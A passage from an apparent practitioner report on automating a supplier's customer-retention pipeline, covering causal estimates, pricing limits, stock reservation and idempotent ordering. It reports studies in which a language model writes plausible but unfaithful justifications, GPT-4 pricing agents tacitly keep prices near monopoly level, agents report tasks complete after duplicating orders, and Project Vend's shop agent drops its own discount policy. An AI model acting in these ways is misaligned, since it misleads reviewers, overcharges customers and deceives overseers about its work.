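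Statistical adjustment can fix some of these errors. In the same simulation, advertising appeared to increase renewals until Dillon and colleagues adjusted for how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) also had to account for several other factors before an estimate from real retail data showed an effect in the right direction. However, a firm can adjust only for what it has recorded, and in the discount example no database field captured how much each customer needed the product. The firm would need a randomised experiment to avoid this problem.

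### What a written justification is worth

CARRE's language model first applies six rules in sequence to label why the customer might leave. For example, a monthly contract with a bill of at least $80 means "price sensitive". Kim and colleagues describe the labels as rules of thumb, not validated causes of churn. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026, assigned the right label in 79.4 percent of 136 cases. Kim and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to address the mistakes, and agreement on the same 136 cases rose to 90.4 percent. They warn that this figure may be optimistic because they had tuned the prompt on those cases. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can follow six if-then rules, which ordinary code can do without error.

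In early experiments, the labelling prompt included the action that the scoring stage had chosen. The model then tended to pick a reason that suited the action instead of applying the rules to the customer. Kim and colleagues call this reverse-reasoning bias, and they removed the action from the prompt to prevent it. They don't report how often it happened. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments by other researchers that found related behaviour. Hints in a prompt influenced models' answers, but the models' written reasoning often didn't mention them.

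Even if the action is removed from the labelling prompt, the model still receives it, along with the label, when writing the explanation that a reviewer would read. The prompt instructs the model to explain why the action is appropriate. In the worked example, the customer had the label "payment friction" because of the electronic checks, and the model wrote, "A 2-Year Contract addresses payment friction with a more stable, predictable billing cycle." But CARRE's contract action doesn't change how the customer pays, and the system chose it because it had the highest score. A reviewer who approved the offer because of that explanation would be relying on a reason that played no part in the decision.

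This kind of mismatch is common. When the model labels a case, it can also propose an action, which the system records but doesn't use. The proposal matched the chosen action in only 3 of 135 cases, although in about a third of cases the model proposed nothing.

Checking the explanations for quality doesn't reliably catch these problems. In one case the model applied the rules in the wrong order, gave the customer the wrong label and wrote a fluent explanation based on that label. Two language-model judges gave the explanation full marks on all three criteria. Kim and colleagues also used a program to check explanations against customer records. They found no contradictions in 66 factual claims, but 80 of the 135 explanations made no claim that the program could check. Four people also rated explanations, but they agreed so little that the researchers discarded their ratings.

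*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes explanations that seem plausible to a reader from those that are faithful to how the decision was made. For a faithful account of an offer, the reviewer needs the scoring table itself, including the rejected actions, their costs and the source of each estimated effect. In the worked example, a reviewer who saw the table would ask what evidence supports the estimate that a two-year contract lowers this customer's risk by 33 points.

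The pipeline can also build readable sentences from templates if needed. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes a LinkedIn system that finds the factors that most influenced an account's score and inserts their values into sentences staff wrote in advance. For example, a salesperson might read that monthly viewers rose from 88 to 116. These sentences show what influenced the score, but not what would change the customer's mind.

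### Offers tested on real customers

LinkedIn tested its system for six months on about 9,000 accounts. Each salesperson saw scores and reasons for a random half of their accounts, and renewal bookings relative to target were 8.08 percent higher for those accounts. Salespeople may have spent less time on the accounts without scores, which could explain part of the difference. The figure covers only salespeople who opened the tool at least once. They decided for themselves what to offer.

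The Boston Globe came closer to automatic selection from a closed catalogue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments on the newspaper's digital subscribers. The second randomly assigned 5,688 people to one of six actions: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card or one of four temporary discounts. The researchers then estimated which action, if any, would bring in the most revenue from each subscriber over three years. The resulting policy gave 23 percent of subscribers nothing, 25 percent the email and 52 percent the smallest price cut, from $6.93 to $5.99 a week for four or eight weeks. The gift card and the two deeper discounts each went to less than 1 percent. CARRE's predicted effects, by contrast, had favoured the most expensive action for nearly everybody.

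Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach was worth $4 million to $5 million over three years across the two experiments, a projection from subscribers' first six months of reading and payments. They checked the method against 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment, and a policy based on projected revenue did about as well as one based on the real figures. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering nothing. An unattended pipeline that evaluates offers by next month's revenue could therefore learn to choose the wrong ones.

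Like CARRE, the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit based its action on a pattern in past data, and it tested that action in a live trial. Users who received few messages from recruiters had been more likely to leave, so the platform moved them up in recruiters' search results. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) reports on the four-week trial, which had about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The odds of leaving were 4.3 percent lower among users exposed to the new ranking, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.128). Many users also appeared in both groups' results, which would make any real effect harder to see.

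A firm also has to measure an offer's effect on everyone who received it, including those who didn't accept. At the South American phone company, 10.1 percent of the customers who didn't accept the new plan left, compared with 6.4 percent of the control group, and those who didn't accept made up nearly the whole contacted group. Only 5.9 percent of those who accepted left, so a pipeline that counted only accepted offers would record this offer as a success and keep making it.

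Some useful offers don't involve money. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* describes a field experiment in which a cloud-computing provider gave 366 of its 2,673 new customers guidance on basic features. This halved the number who left in the first week. The coffee supplier could test a training session the same way, alongside its other three offers. If it randomly assigned the four offers to customers it had not yet contacted, each offer would go to 1,500 customers over ten weeks. With about 20 percent of customers leaving, the trial would reliably detect a difference of around four percentage points between two offers, but would probably miss anything much smaller.

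## Setting prices and discounts

The third step of the coffee supplier's pipeline sets the price or discount for the chosen offer. Depending on the offer, it might look up a price already agreed with the customer, calculate a discount from a written rule, or let a language model decide what to charge. Each method needs its own hard limits, which are rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model.

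| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Hard limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a contract price | Customer, product, quantity and date | One price from the system of record, with its currency and expiry date | Exactly one valid match, or the case stops; price floor |
| Calculate a discount | The current price, the offer code and the rule for that offer | The discount and the new price | Price floor, discount ceiling, total discount budget per run |
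| Let a model choose | Costs, stock, sales history, perhaps rivals' prices or the customer's message | A proposed price | All of the limits on discounts, plus a highest price and a largest change per day |

In the first job, the database returns the price, so a language model can only copy it correctly or introduce an error. If two contract prices are valid for the same date, the code should stop the case instead of picking one. In the second job, a model might help choose the offer code, but ordinary code should do the arithmetic.

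Suppose the supplier rents out a machine for $180 a month. The machine costs it $80 a month, so its margin is $100 a month, or $1,200 a year. The supplier sets a price floor of $150 a month and a ceiling of 15 percent on any single discount. The pipeline then proposes a 10 percent retention discount for a customer who already has a 10 percent loyalty discount. Each discount is under the ceiling, but together they would reduce the charge to $145.80, so the floor blocks the offer.

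Neither limit prevents the pipeline from giving too many discounts. A 15 percent discount for 12 months costs $324 and is within both limits. If a fault made the pipeline give it in all 600 cases in a week, the supplier would lose $194,400. With a budget of $10,000 per run, the pipeline would stop after 30 of these discounts. The code has to keep a running total to enforce the budget, because the data for one case contains nothing about the others.

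The limit on daily changes matters when a model revises the same price repeatedly. With a 5 percent limit, a model that made the largest allowed cut every day could lower the price from $180 to about $154 in three days and would reach the floor on the fourth. The limit gives the supplier time to notice the cuts, but only if somebody checks the prices during those days.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that many commercial pricing tools let firms set a minimum and maximum price.

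### What happened when models set prices

The most detailed public account of a language model setting prices for real customers comes from Project Vend. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over a workplace chat system, but the shop lost money.

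Some of the losses came from quoting prices without checking costs. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others began ordering metal cubes. The agent bought a large batch and offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also missed chances to profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

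Customers also persuaded the agent to give discounts. It handed out numerous discount codes, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that almost all customers qualified for the 25 percent staff discount. The agent agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A pipeline therefore can't rely on a model to follow its stated discount policy, even if the model wrote the policy itself.

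The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two changes related to pricing. The inventory system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, and the agent's instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Quotes became higher and more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It is hard to say how much any one change helped, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

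Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO" to supervise the first. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But the supervisor approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of the supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

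The coffee supplier would have a similar problem if its budget covered only discounts, because a pipeline could stay within budget by issuing credits instead. The budget should cover every way of giving money back.

Price limits alone can also fail to stop a bad agreement. One employee asked the shop to fix a price in advance for a large purchase of onions. The supervisor proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with the two sides later settling the difference from the market price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The price was reasonable, so a price floor would not have stopped the deal, but a closed list of permitted contract types would have, just as a closed catalogue stops invented offers.

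Project Vend had no comparison group, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. Simulations can compare several models under the same conditions. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket using real grocery records, with 96 products, a starting budget of 30,000 and a daily rent of 600. Seven language models each ran the shop for up to 180 days. The main results show only each model's best run, and even in those runs, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted the full period. GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth of the seven, 24,351, which was less than it started with. A program following fixed rules finished with 131,510.

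That program has advantages over the models, including direct access to suppliers' quality scores, but its pricing rule is simple and needs only past sales and the supplier's cost. For each product, it charges the past price that would bring in the most profit on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated the most profitable price from sales and cost records that were also available to the models. GPT-5.5 came closest among the models, but its prices differed from that estimate by 17.9 percent on average, compared with 2.0 percent for the program. The comparison favours the program because its rule targets almost exactly the estimated price. Still, GPT-5.5 had checked all the required information before 97 percent of its price changes and orders, so missing information doesn't explain most of the gap. On a $180 monthly charge, an error of 17.9 percent is about $32, or nearly a third of the coffee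 supplier's margin.

RetailBench has no competing shops. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses another simulation to test whether competitors change the results. Six models each ran a cereal manufacturer for six rounds of 30 simulated days, setting prices for 12 products along with production, purchasing and finance. Each model faced the same 100 problems twice, once against five competitors that followed fixed rules and once against the other five models.

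DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best against competitors that followed fixed rules, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best when the models competed with each other. The two settings produced the same winner on only 21 of the 100 problems. The score is the company's final value, which depends on more than pricing. Still, the results suggest that a firm can't choose a pricing model by testing it only against competitors whose behaviour never changes.

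ERPBench's simulator substituted a default action 275 times when a model's output was missing or malformed, and adjusted 118 production quantities to fit the permitted range. These corrections keep a simulation going, but in a live pipeline they can hide a fault. If a model proposes $12 a month and the code raises it to the $150 floor, the customer gets the lowest permitted price because of an error. It would be safer to reject the price and stop the case.

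### Prices that settle too high

A price floor and a discount ceiling protect the supplier from charging too little. Fish and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which competing agents keep prices high without being told to cooperate.

In one experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. In each round, an agent received both sellers' prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

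Each product cost 1 to make. Customers could buy up to 100 units in total, and the first seller's share depended on both prices, *p₁* and *p₂*:

share = e^((2 − *p₁*)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − *p₁*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p₂*)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy neither product. If both sellers charge about 1.47, neither can earn more in a single round by changing its own price. At this price, the competitive benchmark, each seller earns about 22 per round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn about 34 on each. Two independent sellers would find it hard to hold that price, because a seller that cut its price to 1.65 while the other stayed at 1.93 would earn about 41 in that round.

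The agents nevertheless set prices above the competitive benchmark. Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each of two sets of instructions and measured the last 50 rounds. With instructions not to take actions that undermine profitability, the agents' total profits came close to the monopoly level. With instructions mentioning that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the benchmark. Agents given the first instructions also answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

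The agents' reasoning about price wars seems to be part of the explanation. Fish and colleagues restarted simulations from an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, which is consistent with punishing a competitor for cutting its price.

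There are good reasons to doubt that real markets would behave this way. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple, and their main experiment used a model that was old even by 2025. They report that the results held when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. An independent replication with DeepSeek-V3.1 was less clear-cut. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found prices above the benchmark in 76 percent of runs with the first instructions but only 29 percent with the second. The wording had a similar effect to that in the original experiment, but high prices were the usual result only with the first instructions.

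Another objection is that real sellers differ from each other. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told some agents, which they call patient, to maximise profit over a long period, and others to maximise it over a short one. They also limited some agents' access to competitors' past prices, and had others compete against programs using Q-learning, an older method of learning prices by trial and error.

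| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Unequal access to competitors' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

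Most differences between sellers weakened the effect, but using models of different sizes did not. Keppo and colleagues found that the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Wording the two sellers' instructions differently isn't a reliable safeguard either, since Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they did this. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some agents sustained high prices even when selling identical goods, but that the result also depended on the setting, including how firms deployed the agents and which competitors they faced.

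The risk is probably lower for the coffee supplier's retention discounts than for its public price list. Competitors can't see the discounts it agrees with individual customers, so they have little to respond to. If agents at several suppliers could monitor and update public prices every day, the conditions would be closer to those in the experiments. A price cap would limit the damage, though prices could still settle anywhere below it. A lack of intent wouldn't settle the legal question either. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

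Adding a warning to the instructions is a weak remedy. Garra measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. With the first instructions, telling agents that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.24. Reducing their profits for sustained overcharging lowered it to 0.08, although the agents didn't know the penalty formula. Each condition had only seven runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Since one sentence can change prices this much, the supplier should require the same approval for edits to a pricing agent's instructions as for a new price list.

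### One wrong table, 600 wrong prices

A pipeline that reads prices from a table, with no model choosing them, can still charge the wrong price if the table is wrong. Suppose the supplier raised its monthly charge from $172 to $180, but someone then loads last year's table by mistake. A customer with a 10 percent discount now pays $154.80 instead of $162. This price passes all three automatic checks. It is above the $150 floor, it is 14 percent below the correct charge when the ceiling on discounts is 15 percent, and it differs from the previous day's price by 4.4 percent when the daily limit is 5 percent.

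The budget check is also wrong, because it reads the same table. It records a discount of $17.20 a month, but the customer pays $25.20 less than the current charge. The loss from the old table is only $7.20 a month per customer, but it affects all 600 cases in the run. Every price is too low, so the errors don't partly cancel out, as a model's occasional high and low mistakes would.

A reviewer would find it hard to notice an error in the price table by checking individual cases, because each charge would look plausible and the arithmetic would be correct. Checking ten more cases would make the prices look more trustworthy, since they would all match the table.

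The supplier is more likely to find the error by comparing whole runs. Suppose prices normally vary by about 10 percent between customers. A single price that is 4.4 percent low would not stand out, but the average of 600 prices should vary by only about 0.4 percent if the mix of customers stays the same. A 4.4 percent fall in the average is roughly ten times that, so ordinary code can detect it and stop the run before any offers go out.

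The floor needs its own source of data too. If the pipeline calculates it as cost plus $70 and the table lists the machine's cost as $40 instead of $80, the floor falls from $150 to $110. Project Vend documented a small case of the same weakness, in which the agent priced metal cubes without checking what they had cost, and the error affected a whole product line. The supplier could calculate the floor from its purchase invoices instead of the price table, so that one bad upload can't change both the price and the floor.

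## Checking stock and creating the order

Once the price is set, the coffee supplier's pipeline only has to check stock and create the order. Reading a stock level is among the easiest steps to automate because it takes one database query and changes nothing. Acting on the result is harder because the pipeline may misinterpret the number, and the number may change before the order is created.

Suppose the warehouse holds 12 machines. Eight belong to orders that haven't shipped and three need repair, so the supplier can promise only one to a new customer. A pipeline that reads the quantity on the shelf could sell all 12 and let down 11 customers. Businesses call the number they can safely commit by a given date "available to promise":

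available to promise = usable stock − units already promised + deliveries due by that date

If ten more machines are due on 20 October, the supplier can promise one for today and a total of 11 by the end of the month. But if that delivery is late, ten of those promises fail even though each one passed the check.

### Two cases, one machine

The correct number can still go out of date. In this example, two cases in the same run both need the last free machine.

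| Time | Case A | Case B | Free machines on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Reads the stock level: 1 free | | 1 |
| 09:00:02 | | Reads the stock level: 1 free | 1 |
| 09:00:20 | Creates an order | | 0 |
| 09:00:25 | | Creates an order | −1 or 0 |

The final stock level depends on how the programmer wrote the update. If the code subtracts one from the current value in the record, the stock level falls to −1, which looks wrong. If each case calculates 1 − 1 = 0 and writes back the result, the record shows 0, which looks correct even though there were two orders for one machine.

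A 20-second gap between checking stock and creating the order can matter even at 600 cases a week, because a pipeline could easily check stock for the whole run before creating any orders. If 40 cases in the run called for the newer machine, the check would show the same one as free for all 40. The gap grows to days if the customer has to accept the offer first. Service visits have the same problem, because the pipeline can book two cases into the same technician's free hour.

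The remedy is to reserve the stock in the same database transaction that creates the order. A transaction is a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. For one machine, it works like this:

1. Start a transaction.
2. Reduce the number of free machines by one, on condition that at least one is free.
3. If the condition fails, cancel the transaction and mark the case as out of stock.
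4. Otherwise, record the reservation and the order.
5. Commit the transaction, which makes all the changes permanent.

If two cases reach the second step together, the database makes one wait until the other has finished and then tests the condition again. By then no machine is free, so the case that waited stops. The earlier stock check still helps avoid offers that the supplier can't fulfil, but only the check inside the transaction prevents two orders for the last machine. If a customer needs time to decide, the pipeline can reserve a machine when it makes the offer and release it if the customer doesn't reply within, say, a week.

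Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this kind of protection in the PostgreSQL database. Their 16 operations were system administration tasks, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, but the fault is the same as with stock checks. They had another program change the record between the check and the write. Checking first and writing separately led to unsafe writes in 45.5 percent of trials, the same share as not checking at all. Making the condition part of the write led to no unsafe writes in 3,520 trials. The 45.5 percent figure doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, where changes would rarely be timed so precisely.

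Some systems refuse a write if anything in the record has changed since the program read it. In the same tests, that rule blocked 80 percent of writes when the other change was harmless. At the supplier, it could reject an order because somebody had corrected the machine's description. Checking only the actual requirement blocked none of these harmless cases, but it misses anything the programmer left out. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the stated conditions, and all five got through. If the supplier keeps credit blocks in a separate system, a condition on stock won't stop an order for a blocked customer.

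Another option is to lock the stock record from the first read until the order is created. This works for ordinary programs, which finish in milliseconds, but an agent can hold the lock for minutes. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten workloads in which several agents changed the same systems. With conventional locking, agents got stuck waiting for each other an average of 0.81 times per trial, and the work was only 4 percent faster than when the agents ran one at a time. With no coordination, 13 percent of trials succeeded.

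Locking each call separately is quicker than holding one lock across both, but the stock can still change between the check and the order. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) simulated four agents trying to cancel or readdress the same retail orders. Separate locks left 4.9 conflicting changes per run, compared with 5.0 with no locks. The supplier can avoid both the delay and the gap by letting the model finish its work before ordinary code checks the stock and creates the order in one short transaction.

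Commercial systems also offer reservations. Microsoft's *Create a Sales Validation Agent (preview)* describes their use in Business Central, a system for managing finance, sales and stock. A person reserves stock for a line of an order, and an agent then decides which orders to release for a given shipping date. To be released, an order marked "complete" must have its full quantity reserved, while one marked "partial" needs only some of it reserved.

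### From an offer to an order

Creating an order involves identifying the customer, filling in the fields, validating them, writing the order and confirming it. Microsoft's Sales Order Agent does this in Business Central. It starts from a customer's email rather than a retention offer, but is a useful comparison for the last two steps of the supplier's pipeline.

The agent identifies the customer by searching the registered contacts for the sender's email address. Microsoft then limits the agent to that customer's quotes and orders, so one customer's message can't change another's order. Because this relies heavily on the address, an office manager who looks after two companies could write about one and get an order on the other's account. The supplier's pipeline already has a customer number from the selection step and should pass it along unchanged instead of having a model search for a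 name.

The agent fills in items, quantities, units and delivery dates from the email. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Sales Order Agent*, Business Central's own logic, not the agent, calculates prices and default discounts, and a person handles requests for anything else. The agent also leaves the item variant field empty, so if the supplier stored colours as variants, an order for a black machine might not specify the colour.

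Validation should compare the order with the case that led to it. The customer, offer code and price should match the earlier steps, and the address should belong to the customer's account. A check of each field's format alone would accept a quantity of 10 when the correct quantity is 1.

The pipeline also needs a rule for orders that fail validation. Microsoft's agent can read an error message and adjust its input to get past it. That is harmless if a date is in the wrong format. But if the requested delivery date is impossible, the agent might find another date that passes validation but doesn't suit the customer. In an unattended pipeline, it would be safer to let the model correct only formatting errors and to stop processing the order for any other error.

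The pipeline should create the order in the same transaction that reserves the stock. Before emailing the customer, it confirms the order by reading it back from the system of record and comparing it with the case.

### What the Sales Order Agent does without review

Five settings determine how much of this runs unattended. The defaults come from Microsoft's *Set up Sales Order Agent (preview)*.

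| Setting | Default | When on | When off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select only available items | On | The agent checks stock for the requested date and location | The agent quotes the requested quantity regardless, and availability can become negative |
| Create sales documents | On | The agent creates quotes and orders | The agent only handles emails |
| Review quotes when created and updated | Off | A person confirms each quote before the agent drafts the email | The agent goes straight to drafting the email |
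| Make orders from quotes | On | The agent turns a quote into an order once the customer has agreed and a person has confirmed the email | A person creates the order |
| Review orders when created and updated | Off | A person confirms each order before the agent drafts the email | The agent goes straight to drafting the email |

By default, the agent can find the customer and the items, check stock, create a quote and turn it into an order without a separate review of the quote or the order. However, Microsoft requires a person to review every message to or from a customer. For a simple order, staff confirm four messages: the customer's request, the email with the quote, the customer's acceptance, and the email confirming the order. If 150 of the coffee supplier's 600 weekly cases led to an order this way, staff would confirm 600 messages a week, as many as if they had approved every case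 once.

The last of these reviews happens after the agent has created the order. A reviewer who spots a mistake can still hold back the email. Someone then has to correct the order by hand, because the agent can change quotes but not orders.

With the availability check off, a customer who asks for five machines gets a quote for five even if only one is free. Leaving the check on can lose sales, because if only four of the five are free, the agent drafts a reply saying the machines aren't available. The check counts planned deliveries as well as current stock, so a late delivery can still leave the firm unable to fill an order on time. Microsoft doesn't mention that the check reserves stock, so a firm should test what happens when two customers ask for the last item.

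Other limits reduce the damage the agent can do. It doesn't post documents, the step that records shipments and invoices in Business Central's accounts. It also can't create customers or credit memos, so the supplier would need another tool for its $60 credit. A firm can add an approval workflow, which blocks changes such as releasing a quote until another user approves them. Microsoft tests the agent on more than 70 cases, including stock checks and attempts to obtain unauthorised discounts, but gives no scores.

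Some of these details may already be out of date. Microsoft marks the setup instructions as prerelease, and they restrict the agent to five countries. The FAQ, which appears to be newer, lists the agent as available in every country where Business Central is. It still includes the review of messages but doesn't give defaults for the other settings, so a firm should check those in its own installation.

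### Duplicate orders and request keys

Suppose the pipeline sends an order for one machine and the system of record creates the order, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The pipeline gets the same timeout error it would get if the order had never arrived. Resending the order would give the customer two machines, but if the pipeline never resends after a timeout, some customers will get none.

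An agent can check whether the order exists before retrying, and recent models usually do. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets, and introduced faults. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. Two weaker models did so in 18 percent of runs.

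Checking before retrying doesn't prevent a duplicate if the original request is still on its way. In another of Li's tests, the request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent. The agent checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests went through. The six strongest models produced duplicates in 56 percent of these runs. They produced duplicates in 74 percent of runs when the network delivered a single request twice without an error.

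Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests unless there is a known limit on how late they can be. If a request has been lost, the agent has to send it again to finish the job. But until a late request takes effect, the agent cannot tell it from a lost one, so it will send that one again too. Waiting longer before checking helps but takes more time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour before checking got 84 percent of runs right and took an average of 50 simulated minutes.

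A better solution is a unique request key, which programmers call an idempotency key. The pipeline's code creates a key for the order, such as the case number followed by "order", saves it before the first attempt, and sends it with every attempt. The receiving system stores the key with the order it creates. If the key arrives again, the system returns the original order instead of creating a second one. Li modelled the simulated billing service on the payment company Stripe, which also rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed.

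In Li's main comparison, making every action accept a key reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. When software attached the keys automatically, 94 percent of runs with delays of up to two hours were correct, taking an average of 1.5 simulated minutes. The supplier's code, rather than the model, should therefore create and attach the key.

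The contents of the key also matter. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) includes the approximate time in its keys. If a program crashed and rebuilt its key later, the new key could differ from the original and the retry could create a duplicate order. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) builds keys from the task and the contents of the request, which would merge two genuine orders for the same item within a task. A case number avoids both problems. However, a customer with two cases in successive weeks could still receive two machines, so the supplier needs a separate limit on open retention orders per customer.

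Automatic retries without keys can create duplicates. Many software libraries resend a failed request before the model receives any error. When Li added retries of this kind, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. When Sah and colleagues used a program that resent every failed request up to three times, 66 percent of runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates. When the same model could decide for itself what to do in Li's tests, it produced duplicates in 14 percent of runs with faults that a check could resolve. The tasks differed, but automatic resending probably explains much of the gap.

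Sah and colleagues also found that keys work only if the receiving system supports them. In their standard test, only three of the 12 tasks used a service that supported keys. When the reply went missing, the two commercial models recovered in 33 percent of the runs they could complete when there was no fault. Once the services for all 12 tasks supported keys, recovery rose to 97 percent, with no duplicates.

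When a business system doesn't accept keys, checking before a retry is still much better than retrying blindly. Mansoor and colleagues tested this on two tasks similar to the supplier's: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72 to 20 percent for account activation and from 76 to 20 percent for invoices. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because their method also used keys where possible, and they ran each combination only 25 times with one small model.

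The supplier can find duplicates more reliably by counting orders per case in the system of record every day than by relying on the agent's own report. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they duplicated something.

### When only half of an order exists

A database transaction covers only one database. The supplier might keep orders in its ERP system, credits in a billing system and deliveries in a warehouse system. If the order succeeds and the billing system then fails, the customer gets a machine without the promised discount. Rerunning the whole case could create a second order, and stopping there would leave the first one half finished.

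A key on each request prevents duplicates but doesn't give the pipeline a way to finish an interrupted job. Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-part tasks midway. The agent never recovered with blind retries or with keys on individual requests. When it checked before each retry, it recovered in 26 percent of runs, all in one task where it could look up which part was already done. In the other three tasks, the check gave incomplete information about the unfinished work, or the agent had no permitted way to repair it.

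The supplier should therefore record the progress of each case outside the model. The code logs each request and its key before sending it, then logs the result. If the pipeline crashes, it can read this log and continue from the last confirmed step. If it can't continue, it has to cancel the steps it has already completed.

If the pipeline creates an order and crashes before emailing the customer, the customer gets no confirmation. If it sends the email first, it may confirm an order that doesn't exist. The usual solution is an outbox, a table of messages waiting to go out. The pipeline adds the email to the outbox in the same transaction that creates the order, and a separate program sends it later. *Cordon* (2026) applies the idea to agents in general, holding back all of an agent's outward-facing actions and checking them together before releasing any.

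### Undoing an order

A compensating action is a later transaction that cancels the effect of an earlier one, such as a credit note for a wrong invoice. Database researchers developed the idea in 1987 for long-running work and called it a "saga". A saga divides a job into small transactions, each with a compensating action (*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps. *SagaLLM* (2025) extends this to jobs that several agents share.

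| What the pipeline did | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved a machine | Release the reservation | Another customer may have gone without |
| Created an order that hasn't shipped | Cancel it | The customer may have made plans |
| Credited an account | Reverse the credit | The customer may have seen it or spent it |
| Shipped a machine | Collect it | Two transport bills and a used machine |
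| Sent an email | Send a correction | The customer has read the first one, and the supplier may be legally bound by it |

Compensation rarely restores everything. According to *POLAR* (2026), researchers in automated planning call an action reversible only if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. By that standard, few entries in the table are fully reversible. Li similarly counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

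The supplier should write its compensating actions in advance, as ordinary code. If an agent works out how to undo its own steps instead, it might make mistakes, and staff would have nothing to inspect beforehand. *POLAR* similarly criticizes earlier research systems because people can audit their rollbacks only after they have run.

Actions that can't be undone are better delayed. Mohammadi and colleagues' system carries out an agent's reversible actions immediately, but holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until everything else in the task has succeeded. They tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task had failed or the plan had changed.

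| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and running again | 200 |
| Holding emails until the task succeeds | 0 |
| Holding irreversible actions, but with emails wrongly labelled | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The last row shows how much depends on somebody labelling each action correctly.

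The benefit is less clear for actions that the system can undo. In tests with 30 simulated customer-service tasks from a shop, each request had a 30 percent chance of a fault. Mohammadi and colleagues' system completed 57 percent of the tasks cleanly, while most alternatives completed between 0 and 7 percent. But restoring a saved state and running again completed 53 percent, and 30 tasks are too few to tell whether the system did better than that. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026, and faults would be much rarer in a real business.

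Few agent systems have a built-in way to undo their changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. A firm that buys an agent should therefore ask how to cancel each action it can take, and test the answer by deliberately interrupting an order.

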